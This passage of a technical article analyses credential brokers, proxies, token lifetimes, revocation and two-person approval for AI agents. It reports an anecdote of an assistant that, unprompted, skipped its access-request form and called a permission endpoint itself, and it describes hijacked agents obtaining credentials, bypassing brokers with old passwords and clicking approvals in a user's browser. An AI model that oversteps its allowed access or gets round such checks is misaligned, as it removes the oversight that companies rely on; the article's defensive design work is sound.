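Still, Hartman's own rules would also send most calls through the proxy if Posta is right about how few services support DPoP. The draft requires sender-constrained tokens and uses the proxy when a service doesn't support DPoP. Hartman avoids this result only because the draft elsewhere lists DPoP as a second-stage feature, so a basic broker would issue ordinary bearer tokens. In practice, a company has to choose between tokens that work for a few minutes for anyone who copies them and a proxy that handles every call.

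An agent using the agentgateway proxy sends its call without a credential for the target service. The proxy checks the company's policy, adds the credential, forwards the call and returns only the response. For some services, the proxy can obtain the credential when needed through token exchange. GitHub, Slack and Salesforce don't offer token exchange from a company's own login system, so a person has to consent in a browser first.

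Suppose Ruth's agent calls GitHub for the first time. The proxy refuses the call and returns a link. Ruth opens the link and grants access, and the proxy stores her GitHub tokens under her name. From then on, it adds her token to each permitted call that her agent makes. This works badly if the first call comes at 2:10 a.m., because somebody has to wake Ruth to open the link. After she grants access, the proxy has standing privilege on GitHub in her name. The agent can't leak her token, but the proxy's policy has to limit what the agent can do through the proxy.

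A newer mechanism called ID-JAG lets an administrator's policy replace the consent screen. Few services support it so far, and Posta points out that the proxy still has to store the token it receives.

An agent still needs a credential to identify itself to a proxy, which Posta overlooks in writing that a proxy leaves nothing on the agent's side worth stealing. In agentgateway, the agent presents a token from the company's login system, and a thief who copied that token could try sending calls through the proxy. But the company runs the proxy, so it can require DPoP there, as Hartman's draft does, even if GitHub never supports it.

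A proxy can also count the agent's calls, which a broker that only issues tokens cannot directly observe. A fifteen-minute token for restarting the ordering service could allow one restart or a hundred, but a proxy could refuse the third restart.

### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none, as happens in prompt injection. Hartman's article describes a case that didn't involve an AI agent. In February 2024, two SANS instructors, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, reported a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud. Customers give this security service broad access to their cloud accounts so that it can scan them. They found that, under certain conditions, the service could disclose one customer's security findings to unauthorized outsiders. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

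Extra identifiers can help when another company's software has access to a company's account. AWS lets the owner of a role require an agreed external ID, so that users in the other company's account can assume the role only if they have the ID. Extra identifiers don't help with prompt injection, because a hijacked agent already has every identifier it is supposed to have.

Like the agent, the broker can become a confused deputy. If the planted delivery address makes the maintenance agent request repeated restarts, the broker may well issue the tokens, because the agent's identity is genuine and its scope includes restarts.

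Hartman's article underestimates this problem. It describes an agent that reads AWS performance data, queries a database, creates support tickets and sends Slack messages. Without a broker, the agent holds four long-lived credentials. Hartman argues that with a broker, an attacker who uses prompt injection gets only a performance-data token that expires within a minute, and can't reach the other three services because those credentials "do not exist yet".

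That is correct for a thief who copies the token, but an attacker who controls the agent can have it request the other three credentials. The company's rules allow the agent to have them, and a broker that approves routine requests automatically will issue them. The broker still helps, because it can detect unusual requests and refuse anything outside the agent's permitted scope.

Hartman's draft also recommends checking for requests in which the agent and its task don't match. But the agent fills in the task reference itself, so a hijacked agent can cite that night's genuine maintenance task. The check would be more reliable if the system that assigns tasks kept its own record and the broker compared requests against it. Even then, the check would not detect a harmful restart during a task that permits restarts.

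### Going around the broker

These protections fail if the agent can find a database password in an old configuration file and connect directly. Hartman would give only the delivery service access to the vault. The agent would have no network connection to the vault, no permission to read its secrets and no access to its files.

Hartman also wants the network to make the agent use the broker. Firewall rules can block direct connections to the services behind it, or the company can configure its internal address system to send the agent to the proxy instead. Hartman bases this on experience with cloud access security brokers, which control how employees use online services. They worked better when the network blocked direct access than when they relied on the user's software to send traffic through them.

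But a complete block works only with a proxy. An agent with a minted token has to connect to the target service directly, so the same firewall rule would stop its legitimate work. Hartman also suggests a small program that intercepts the agent's outgoing calls and checks that each one carries a token from the broker. This fits minting better, but it puts another component in the path of every call, which is one of the drawbacks minting was supposed to avoid.

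An attacker may also send data through an allowed connection, such as the agent's chat channel. Hartman therefore recommends comparing the target service's log with the broker's. If the orders database records a call that doesn't match any credential in the broker's log, someone may have bypassed the broker. The company can also plant fake credentials that no task needs and set an alert for any attempt to use them. Hartman acknowledges that network controls may not be feasible on shared development machines, where these checks would matter most.

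### When an attacker takes over the broker

A broker removes secrets from many agents but gives one system access to all those secrets. Hartman's motivating example is the March 2026 theft involving LiteLLM, a gateway that held keys for many AI providers. Posta acknowledges the same problem with agentgateway, whose database holds every user's stored tokens.

Hartman rates a compromise of the delivery service as critical. The draft calls for restricted network access, no command-line access and immediate removal of secrets from memory after use. An attacker inside the delivery service could still copy each secret while it is briefly in memory, and Hartman accepts that minting can't eliminate this risk. The separate decision service doesn't help here, because an attacker with the long-lived credentials no longer needs the broker's approval.

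Posta describes a way to protect stored tokens. The proxy encrypts them, a separate key service holds the master key, and another broker has to authorize each decryption. A thief who copied only the database could not use the tokens, but an attacker who controlled the running proxy could still steal tokens as the proxy decrypted them for normal calls.

Hartman's list of threats doesn't include theft of the key that the decision service uses to sign approvals. The delivery service acts on signed approvals, so a thief who has the key and can reach the delivery service could approve any access that the vault's credentials allow, without breaking into the vault.

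The draft requires the delivery service to check only for a signed decision from the decision service, even though human approvers also sign their responses. An attacker who compromises the decision service could therefore forge a decision that falsely records a human's approval. According to the draft, such an attacker gains only automatic approvals, because riskier requests still need a human, but this is true only if the delivery service verifies the human's approval for itself.

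Hartman proposes an extension that would increase the danger by having other services directly accept tokens issued by the broker. A thief with the broker's token-signing key could then create tokens without contacting the broker, so the broker's log would not record them. Stopping the thief would require every service to stop trusting the key, which would also cut off legitimate agents until the broker had a new one.

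For privilege changes, the company can at least avoid relying on the decision service's key alone. The delivery service should require signatures from two human approvers and verify them itself, and the decision service should have no access to the approvers' signing keys.

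## Choosing how long a credential lasts

The company has to choose an expiry time for every token the broker issues. Hartman's sample request is for a sixty-second token, while Kerberos tickets lasted eight hours. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token, but the agent must fetch tokens more often and is more likely to lose access in the middle of a job.

### How much time expiry takes from a thief

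Suppose a thief copies one of the maintenance agent's bearer tokens. Let L be the token's lifetime and d the delay before the thief first uses the copy. Assume the thief is equally likely to copy the token at any moment in its lifetime.

The copy works only if the token had more than d left when the thief took it, and the probability of that is (L − d)/L. When the copy does work, the time left is anywhere between zero and L − d, which averages (L − d)/2. Multiplying the two gives the expected usable time:

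```
(L − d)² / (2L)    if d is less than L
0                  otherwise
```

If a token lasts 15 minutes and a thief needs ten minutes to start using it, the stolen copy works one time in three, and then for 2.5 minutes on average, so the expected time of use is about 0.8 minutes. The table gives results for other lifetimes. Its last column assumes the thief acts after one second and sends ten requests a second until the token expires.

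| Lifetime | Expected time, 10-minute delay | Expected time, 1-second delay | Expected requests, 1-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 710 minutes | 720 minutes | 431,990 |
| 1 hour | 21 minutes | 30 minutes | 17,990 |
| 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 4,490 |
| 5 minutes | None | 2.5 minutes | 1,490 |

Short lifetimes work very well against a slow thief. Cutting the lifetime from 24 hours to 15 minutes reduces the thief's expected access time from almost twelve hours to under a minute, and a five-minute token has always expired by the time the thief tries it. If the thief's software acts within a second, the expected access time is close to half the lifetime. A 15-minute token still allows about 4,490 requests in that case, which could be enough to copy every log file the agent can read.

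Using the average delay between theft and use underestimates the risk from fast thieves. If half of all thieves act after one second and half after twenty minutes, the average delay is about ten minutes. Calculating from that average gives a thief an expected 0.8 minutes of use from a stolen 15-minute token. The correct figure is 3.7 minutes, all of it from the fast thieves, because the token expires before the slow ones act. A company should therefore do the calculation for an automated thief.

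The formula assumes that the thief steals only one token, that nobody revokes it, and that the service checks the expiry time but doesn't require proof of a private key. Theft at a random moment is a reasonable assumption for a crash report or a backup, but malware on the agent's machine can copy each token as it arrives. A 15-minute token then gives the thief almost the full 15 minutes, enough for 8,990 requests. The formula also leaves out how often thefts happen. The delays and request rate here are illustrations, and a company should replace them with its own numbers.

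An alternative is to limit the number of calls a credential allows, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation report, proposes. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated this with an agent that makes 100 calls a second and continues after the issuer revokes its access. With sixty-second tokens, the agent made 6,000 unauthorized calls. When the issuer sent a revocation notice that took five seconds to arrive, it made 500. When each credential allowed only 50 calls, it made 50, and a faster agent could not have made more.

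Parakhin's simulation did not test real systems, and these results follow directly from its formulas. Still, a call limit suits agents because it caps the number of calls however fast an agent makes them. The service or a proxy has to count the calls, because a thief's software won't. The limit also has to fit the action, since fifty log reads may be harmless but a single deletion may not be. Until someone revokes the agent's access, it can get a new credential for another fifty calls.

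### Where the calculation stops applying

An intruder who controls the agent's machine, or whose planted instructions the agent is following, can have the agent request a new token whenever one expires. The intruder then keeps access until someone notices and cuts off the agent, and the last token expires. If it takes three days to cut off the agent, the intruder uses 864 five-minute tokens in a row. Each request still leaves a log entry and gives the broker a chance to refuse, whereas a three-day token would need only one request.

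Similarly, if a thief copies the credential that the agent uses to get its tokens, the lifetime to put into the formula is that credential's. In Hartman's design, for example, a thief who copies the one-hour identity document and its private key can request sixty-second tokens until the document expires, so the lifetime is an hour.

Refresh tokens cause the same problem for much longer. Many OAuth services issue a refresh token along with the access token, the token the agent sends with its calls. When the access token expires, the agent's software exchanges the refresh token for a new access token, so nobody has to log in again. According to Okta's *What is the lifetime of the JWT tokens*, access tokens from Okta's built-in server last 60 minutes and refresh tokens last 90 days. If a thief copies both and waits ten minutes, the formula gives about 45 days of access instead of 21 minutes.

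By default, Microsoft's refresh tokens expire after 90 days of inactivity, so a thief who keeps using one doesn't reach the limit. Companies can no longer change that default, but they can use separate sign-in rules to make people log in more often. In the Help Net Security interview, Thakker calls a refresh token in the agent's environment "a long-lived secret by another name". The maintenance agent doesn't need one for its own work, because it can attest again whenever it needs a token. When it acts for Ruth, the broker or proxy can keep her refresh token where the agent can't read it.

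A deletion, a copied customer list or a new database account also outlasts the token that made it possible. When a single request can do the damage, the risk depends on whether the stolen token still works when the thief uses it. The probability that it does is (L − d)/L, where L is the token's lifetime and d is the delay between theft and use. For a thief who acts within a second, that is 99.9% with a 15-minute token and 98% with a 60-second token. Shortening the lifetime barely reduces this kind of harm, so the company has to prevent it by limiting the token's scope.

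A hijacked agent may also have written the attacker's instruction into its memory or a shared configuration file. The next session would read the instruction and resume the attack with fresh credentials. Thakker therefore says recovery means cleaning everything the agent could write to, as well as revoking its access.

### Revocation and its delay

Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead a company to revoke an agent's credentials. Some are routine, such as the end of a task, the removal of a tool or a change of prompt or model. Others are signs of trouble, such as a leaked credential, poisoned memory or an abnormal pattern of calls. The researchers also distinguish suspending or retiring an agent from deleting it, so that its audit records survive.

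How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the receiving service checks tokens. For some tokens, the service has to query the issuer, which can reply that the token is no longer valid. A self-contained token carries its permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer, so the service can check the signature itself. This is faster and works even when the issuer is down. But if the company revokes a self-contained one-hour token five minutes after issue, a service that never contacts the issuer will accept it for another 55 minutes.

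The service could query the issuer anyway, but Subramanian and Sengupta point out that this adds a network trip to each transaction. If the service also has to check every parent token in a chain of agents, the delay grows with the length of the chain.

The issuer can also send out notices when it revokes a credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sharing security events, including revocations, in close to real time. The same report calls revocation largely unsolved when agents pass narrower tokens down a chain without contacting the issuer, because there is no clear mechanism for sending the notice down that chain.

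Microsoft's continuous access evaluation notifies participating services of certain events, such as the closure of a user's account, so that they can reject a token before it expires. Microsoft uses these notices to justify longer lifetimes. According to its *Configurable token lifetimes*, software that supports continuous access evaluation may receive tokens that last up to 28 hours. That is reasonable for services that receive the notices, but would be a poor choice for a service that doesn't.

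Hartman accepts that there will always be some delay for minted tokens, even with notices, because services store earlier authorization decisions and network connections fail. His main remedy is to give the tokens a very short lifetime.

Revoking a credential can also fail to stop work the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent may have already used its token to create another token, start a job that runs on its own, or authorize the first stage of an operation whose final stage doesn't check the token again. If the maintenance agent has scheduled a restart for 4 a.m., revoking its token at 3 a.m. may not cancel the restart. The company has to find and stop such jobs separately.

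Short lifetimes limit the harm when revocation fails. If the maintenance agent misbehaves, the company can have the broker stop issuing it tokens. With five-minute tokens, the agent can then make no new calls to the database or the log store after five minutes, even if neither checks for revocation. This may be the best reason for short lifetimes, because it applies to a hijacked agent as well as a stolen token. The company still has to notice the problem first.

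### How long leaked secrets stay valid

A permanent key works until someone revokes it, and people often don't. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched ten million websites for keys leaked in their pages. They tested keys for 14 services, including AWS, GitHub and OpenAI, and found 1,748 that still worked. Archived copies showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average, and for as long as five years.

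The researchers then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of keys on the sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. The number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone with an old copy of the page could still use it. After 172 days, 660 keys still worked.

The 12-month average probably overstates how long a typical leak lasts. The researchers looked for keys that still worked in September 2025, and such a sample misses most keys that owners revoke quickly. The response to the emails is better evidence of the problem, because most of the keys still worked after a direct warning.

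*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. It also reports 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol. Commits co-written by the coding agent Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, also retested secrets that had worked in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

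These figures come from a vendor with an interest in the problem, so *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) separates them from peer-reviewed evidence. It notes, however, that an academic study by Meli and colleagues also found that many secrets on GitHub stayed valid long after they leaked. The growth rate is less certain because GitGuardian's reported 34% rise in 2025 implies about 21 million secrets in 2024, but its earlier count for that year was 23.8 million.

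Expiry works best against leaks like these, because a 24-hour token is useless to someone who finds it on a web page a month later.

### Limits on current platforms

A company can't always choose the lifetime it wants, because each platform sets its own limits.

AWS gives the range for a role session in *durationSeconds* and the default in *maxSessionDuration*. Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for companies, lets customers set access-token lifetimes. *Using configurable token lifetimes in Microsoft Entra ID, .NET and Microsoft Graph* (damienbod, 2026) reported in May that this feature was now generally available. The default lifetime is usually a random value between 60 and 90 minutes, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in a forum post, *Lifetime Validation Expired*. Microsoft's *Configure tokens* covers Azure AD B2C, a separate service for customer logins.

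| Credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, depending on the role's setting |
| Microsoft Entra ID access token | 10 minutes | 60 to 90 minutes, chosen at random | 1 day, or 28 hours with continuous access evaluation |
| Microsoft Azure AD B2C access token | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Okta access token, built-in server | Fixed at 1 hour | 1 hour | Fixed at 1 hour |
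| Okta access token, custom server | 5 minutes | Depends on the company's policy | 24 hours |
| GitHub installation token | Fixed at 1 hour | 1 hour | Fixed at 1 hour |

None of these platforms issues a token that lasts less than five minutes. A company that wants sixty-second access therefore needs a service that accepts tokens from the company's own issuer, or a proxy that stops forwarding calls after a minute.

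If the broker runs under one AWS role and uses it to assume another, AWS limits the resulting session to one hour, even if the second role's maximum is 12 hours. AWS calls this role chaining. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* lists an exception for applications that get their permissions from a role on an EC2 instance, a virtual machine rented from AWS.

Protocols for communication between agents can be looser about how long tokens last. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares three of them. It reports that Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) doesn't enforce any expiry, CORAL's tokens last 24 hours by default, and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

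Most of their findings on lifetimes come from specifications and earlier papers. They attacked a real CORAL server and their own simulation of ACP but didn't test A2A. They classed CORAL's lifetime weakness as theoretical. The groups behind A2A and ACP had announced plans to unify the two protocols, so the comparison may already be out of date.

In one experiment, the CORAL server accepted a connection in all 50 trials from a client that had a valid session number but an invalid key. Expiry gives no protection if the server doesn't check the credential.

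### What short lifetimes cost

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each with one token at a time. The broker issues about 2.8 tokens a second if they last an hour, 33 if they last five minutes, and 167 if they last sixty seconds. If each agent has separate tokens for logs and restarts, these rates double. A well-built broker can probably handle this load, but each token may involve a policy check, a vault lookup and an audit entry. Microsoft also warns that shorter lifetimes hurt performance.

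These rates assume that the agents renew at different times. If all 10,000 agents start at 2:00 a.m. after a power cut, they will all request new five-minute tokens at 2:05. Microsoft randomizes its default token lifetime to prevent such spikes, and a broker could vary each token's lifetime slightly too.

Short lifetimes also make a broker outage more disruptive. If expiry times are evenly spread, a five-minute outage cuts off about 830 of the 10,000 agents with one-hour tokens, but all of them with five-minute tokens. Agents with one-hour tokens can work through the outage if they renew every 30 minutes, though the broker then issues twice as many tokens. Renewing five-minute tokens halfway through their lifetime doesn't prevent agents from losing access.

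Long jobs can outlast their tokens. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023) describes scripts that retrieve tens or hundreds of thousands of items and can stop with an "unauthorized" error if the token expires before they finish. To prevent this, a script can check the remaining time and get a new token before the old one expires. For an agent, software outside the model should do this, because a model that receives the error may look for another way to finish the task, such as an old password in a configuration file.

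An interrupted change is harder to repair than an interrupted read. Suppose the maintenance agent has permission to edit the orders database's access policy. It removes an old rule, but its token expires before it can add the replacement. The ordering service now has no access to the database, which nobody approved. The company can avoid this by putting both edits in one transaction, so that they take effect together or not at all. If the database doesn't support that, the agent's software should check that the token has enough time left for both edits before starting the first.

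Expiry also depends on two clocks that may differ, because the issuer sets the expiry time by its own clock and the database checks it against another. If the database's clock runs two minutes fast, a five-minute token lasts three minutes and a sixty-second token has expired before it arrives. If it runs two minutes slow, a sixty-second token lasts three minutes. Louck and colleagues note that ACP's reliance on external clocks creates this risk on unstable networks. A service can prevent false rejections by allowing for two minutes of difference, but this gives a thief two extra minutes with every stolen token.

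### Choosing lifetimes for the maintenance agent

The company can work through the agent's credentials in this order:

1. Time each task on a bad night, and add a margin for slow networks and clock differences. The result is the shortest workable lifetime.
2. Look up the platform's minimum. If the task needs less time than that, either accept the longer lifetime or put a proxy in front of the service.
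3. Calculate the exposure to an automated thief, which is roughly half the lifetime multiplied by the number of requests per second that the service accepts.
4. If the exposure is too high, or if a single request could do serious harm, narrow the scope or limit the number of calls.
5. Find every credential that the agent can use to get another one, including refresh tokens, and repeat the calculation for the one that lasts longest.
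6. Check that the broker can handle the renewals, and decide how long an outage the agents must be able to work through.

Suppose that reading the logs takes up to four minutes, while a restart request and a policy change each take a few seconds. The choices might then be:

| Credential | Lifetime | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | 1 hour | The agent must attest again to replace it |
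| Log reading | 15 minutes | Read-only access to one service's logs |
| Restart | 2 minutes | One service, and no more than two restarts a night |
| Policy change | 10 minutes | One approved change to one database |

The logs are in an AWS storage bucket, so the log-reading token has to last at least 15 minutes, even though the task takes four. At ten requests a second, an automated thief could expect to make about 4,490 requests with it. That is probably too many if the logs contain customers' addresses. The company could stop logging the addresses, or it could send the reads through a proxy that allows only the number of reads needed for a diagnosis.

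The restart takes seconds, and most of the two minutes allows for differences between clocks. An automated attacker who stole this token could expect almost a minute of use, which is enough for hundreds of restart requests. The limit of two restarts therefore protects the service better than the expiry time does. A proxy has to enforce that limit across the whole night, because if the count reset with each new token, a hijacked agent could restart the service twice every two minutes.

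The identity document needs the most protection, because a thief who copied it and its private key could request new log and restart tokens for up to an hour. Halving the document's lifetime would halve that time but double the number of attestations. Keeping the private key in secure hardware would give more protection, because the thief could not then use the document from another machine.

The ten-minute lifetime of a policy-change token starts when the broker issues it, after both approvals, so waiting for the second approver doesn't reduce the agent's working time. An approval can become outdated during a long wait, so it needs a separate expiry time.

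## Deciding which privilege changes need two approvals, and whose

The maintenance agent gets its ten-minute token for a policy change only after two people have approved that change. The company still has to decide which other changes need two approvals. Changes to the database's access policy are an obvious case, but an agent can get the same access through changes that don't look like permission changes.

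### Judging a change by its effect

Suppose the company requires two approvals before anyone grants the maintenance agent a role. The agent can still edit the script that restarts the ordering service, and the deployment system runs that script with administrator rights. If the agent adds a line that creates a database account, the next restart will create the account without requiring two approvals, because nobody granted the agent a role.

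A rule based on effects would cover this case. A change is a privilege change if it lets the agent, or someone acting through it, do something new, keep access for longer, or act with less chance of anyone noticing or stopping it. That takes in much more than role grants:

| Change | How it could widen the maintenance agent's authority |
|---|---|
| Creating an account or key | The new login works after the agent's own token has expired |
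| Editing an access policy | The agent can add itself as a reader of the orders table |
| Extending a lifetime or raising a limit | A restart token that lasts a month is close to standing privilege |
| Opening a network route | A payroll password from an old file becomes usable once the agent can reach the payroll database |
| Changing the approver list | Somebody can add an approver who will agree |
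| Disabling logs | The agent has the same permissions, but nobody can find out how it used them |
| Altering code that a more privileged system will run | That system carries out the agent's instructions with its own rights |

Snowflake, a cloud database company, has one of the broader lists of changes that need approval among current products. Its *Multi-party Approval* covers grants of administrator roles and changes to network rules, login policies, the settings that restrict its AI features, and the approval policy itself. It also covers single sign-on, because whoever controls single sign-on controls who can log in as an approver. The list also includes changes to how long customers can recover deleted data. Shortening that period gives nobody a new permission, but it can make a later deletion permanent.

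Removing something can also widen access. If the agent deletes a rule that denies it access to the orders table, it gains that access. An attacker who revokes other administrators' roles may end up as the only administrator left, so Snowflake's list includes revoking those roles as well as granting them. But one person should be able to cut off the agent's own credentials immediately.

A hijacked agent could also split a large change into small ones. If adding a minute to a token's lifetime needs only one approval, sixty such requests add an hour. The company should therefore compare each request with the last state that two people approved, so that it counts the small changes together.

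### The assistant that skipped its own request form

An agent may attempt a privilege change even when its job is only to request one. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, describes testing an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Although nobody had told it to and no attacker was involved, the assistant skipped the request within seconds and called the permission endpoint, the address where software changes who has access.

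This is one anecdote, and Vuppala doesn't say which model the assistant used or whether the call succeeded. It is still a clear case of overstepping and shows why a list of protected changes can't be just an instruction to the model. Vuppala's remedy is to give the agent a connection that can only check access. A separate provisioning service has the credential for changing access, and it acts only when the workflow contains an approval. The application then refuses the agent's direct call to change access, whether a deadline, a planted instruction or the model's own reasoning prompted it.

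The orders database should likewise reject any attempt by the maintenance agent to apply a policy change itself.

### Sorting the maintenance agent's actions

Requiring two approvals for everything would overload the approvers. A reasonable rule is to require two when a change outlasts the task, can be used to gain further access, or could do serious harm in a single use. One approval is enough for an exception that ends by itself and has none of those effects. The company might sort the agent's actions this way:

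| Action | Approvals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ordering service's logs | None | The access is routine, read-only and brief |
| Restart the service, up to twice a night | None | The limit prevents a long series of outages |
| Propose a policy change | None | A proposal has no effect until people approve it |
| Restart the service a third time | One | The exception covers one restart and then ends |
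| Read another service's logs for 15 minutes | One | The access is brief, provided the logs contain no passwords or customer data |
| Change the orders database's access policy | Two | One edit could expose every customer's orders |
| Create an account or key | Two | The new login outlasts the task |
| Permanently raise the restart limit or a token's lifetime | Two | The automatic actions are safe only because of these limits |
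| Connect a new tool or open a network route | Two | The agent could use it to send out what it already reads |
| Edit the restart script | Two | The deployment system runs it with administrator rights |
| Disable logs or change the approvers | Two | Either change weakens every other control |

Thakker is stricter about some of these changes. In the Help Net Security interview, his policy for coding agents forbids agents from changing their own policy or configuration at all. The table is compatible with that rule if the agent only proposes such a change and another system makes it after two people approve.

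Hartman's broker design also sorts requests, but its ordinary tiers never require two approvers. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically and sends moderate ones to one person's device. High-risk, destructive or administrator-level requests go to one person, who must log in with a passkey or security key. Two-person approval appears only in the procedure for emergency access, which skips the broker's policy check.

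Under these tiers, a change to the orders database's access policy normally needs approval from one person, but from two in an emergency. This makes some sense because the second person partly replaces the missing policy check. But strong authentication only establishes who approved the change, and doesn't protect against an approver who is careless, deceived or malicious. A company that adopts Hartman's design should add a tier with two human approvers for the changes marked "two" in the table.

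### Who the two parties are

"Two-party approval" can describe three different arrangements.

**The requester plus one approver** is the rule in Google Workspace, Google's office software. According to Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, an administrator who tries to turn off two-step login has to wait for another administrator to agree, so two people consider the change. If an AI agent makes the request, only one person considers it, and a planted instruction may have produced the request. This rule is therefore too weak for the maintenance agent.

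**Requiring two approvers besides the requester** means two humans consider every change, whoever asked for it. This option suits agents best, but a request stalls if either approver is away.

**Letting any two members of a group approve** makes absences matter less, because others can step in. AWS's approval feature works this way, requiring teams of at least three people and at least two approvals. However, a requester may be able to choose the two least careful members or keep asking until two agree.

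Snowflake requires two approvals by default, but the requester's own approval counts if the requester is on the approver list. Software accounts can't be approvers, so a request the maintenance agent files under one still needs approval from two humans. If the agent files it under Ruth's login, Ruth's approval counts and only one other person has to agree. A company can turn off self-approval. If it instead left self-approval on and lowered the minimum to one, a listed requester could apparently approve the change alone. Snowflake recommends requiring at least two approvals in every rule.

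The company also has to choose approvers who know different things. Hartman would send each request to the agent's owner or to the owner of the service the agent wants to use. For a change that needs two approvals, the company could ask both owners. The maintenance agent's owner can judge whether the request fits the agent's job, and the database's owner can judge what the new policy would expose.

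### How one person can fill both places

Many administrators have one account for everyday work and another for privileged tasks. If an administrator requests a change from one and approves it from the other, the approval system records two accounts, but only one person made the decision. Google offers approvals for data exports to customers with two or more "super admin accounts" (Google, 2025), but one person could have all of them. The approval system should link every account to a person and count each person once.

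A person can use an agent as the second account in a two-party approval. For example, Ruth could ask the maintenance agent to propose a change and then approve it herself, as if someone else had proposed it. The token described earlier names both Ruth and the agent, so the approval system can stop anyone named in the request from approving it, but only if the agent's software passes Ruth's name along.

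If the agent controls a browser where Ruth is logged in, it might also be able to approve a request as her by clicking the approve button. For higher-risk requests, Vuppala recommends that approval require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check.

The third route is control of the approver list or the approvers' logins. An administrator could add a friend to the list, or reset an approver's password and vote as that approver. Snowflake blocks the deletion of an active approver's account, and it requires approval before anyone resets an approver's password or changes their email address. In AWS's feature, a team must approve changes to its own team, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. That protection starts only when every invited approver has accepted, and one administrator chooses the original members, so somebody else should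 check the first list.

Since May, approvers for AWS's isolated backup vaults have also had to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address (AWS, 2026). This stops someone who has only the approver's login, but not someone who can also read the approver's email.

Microsoft separates the two roles more firmly. Its Resource Guard protects backups on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, by requiring permission on a second resource that a different person owns. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* warns that the backup administrator must not have administrative rights over the guard. The strongest version puts the guard in a separate tenant, which is a Microsoft customer directory with its own administrators. In Google Workspace, by contrast, a reviewer must also have the privilege to make the change. Such a reviewer understands the setting, but an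 attacker could use any reviewer's account to request the same change.

### What a second approval is worth

Let p be the probability that an approver passes a bad change. Let r be the correlation between the two approvers' mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones. If both approvers have the same p, the probability that both pass a bad change is:

```
p² + r × p × (1 − p)
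```

If each approver passes 20% of bad changes and their mistakes are independent, the probability that both pass a given bad change is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, that probability rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points, to 12%. The second approver then stops only 40% of the bad changes that the first one passes, compared with 80% if their mistakes were independent.

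A second approver also refuses some good changes. If each wrongly refuses 5% of them, independent approvers both accept 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and block about 10%. The table applies the same correlation to both kinds of mistake:

| Correlation | Bad changes that pass | Good changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver only | 20% | 5% |
| 0 | 4% | 9.8% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% |
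| 1 | 20% | 5% |

These error rates are illustrative, but they show why the company should reserve two approvals for serious changes. Suppose ten of every thousand requests are bad. Adding a second independent approver stops 1.6 more bad changes and blocks about 47 more good ones. The second approver is worthwhile if a bad change does more than about 30 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one, before counting the approvers' time. That is probably true of a bad change to the orders database's access policy but not of a third restart.

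Two approvers are more likely to make the same mistake when they rely on the same information. If both read only the agent's summary, they can both be misled by it. An approver who knows a trusted colleague has already agreed may also look less carefully. The company can reduce both risks by hiding the first vote until the second person has voted, and by having each approver check the change against a different source.

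If any two members of a group can approve a change, more bad changes get through when everyone considers the request independently and a refusal doesn't end it. With a group of three, 10.4% of bad changes get two approvals. With a group of five, 26% do, which is worse than with a single approver. The larger group blocks almost no good changes, but only because two approvals are so easy to get. Snowflake avoids this by letting one rejection end the request. The first two votes then decide the outcome, and the share of bad changes approved returns to 4% however large the group is. The requester must not be able to file the same change again with different approvers.

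### Whether an AI model can be the second approver

A model could review the maintenance agent's request at 2:10 a.m. without waking anyone. It could read every line of a long policy and compare it with the open incident. Google Cloud already allows this in Privileged Access Manager, its service for granting roles temporarily. The *Privileged Access Manager overview* suggests using agents or other software accounts as approvers, for example to check a request against a ticket. The option is off by default, according to *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings*. Snowflake doesn't allow software accounts to approve requests.

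An ordinary program can check that a ticket exists without using a model, and no text in the ticket can manipulate the result. It is harder to decide whether a model's judgment adds enough to count as one of two approvals.

The main argument against this is that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56 on that set and 0.60 on a second set about safety. If two approvers each pass 20% of bad changes, a correlation of 0.56 means that 13% of bad changes get past both.

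Choosing the second model from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among models that were individually accurate.

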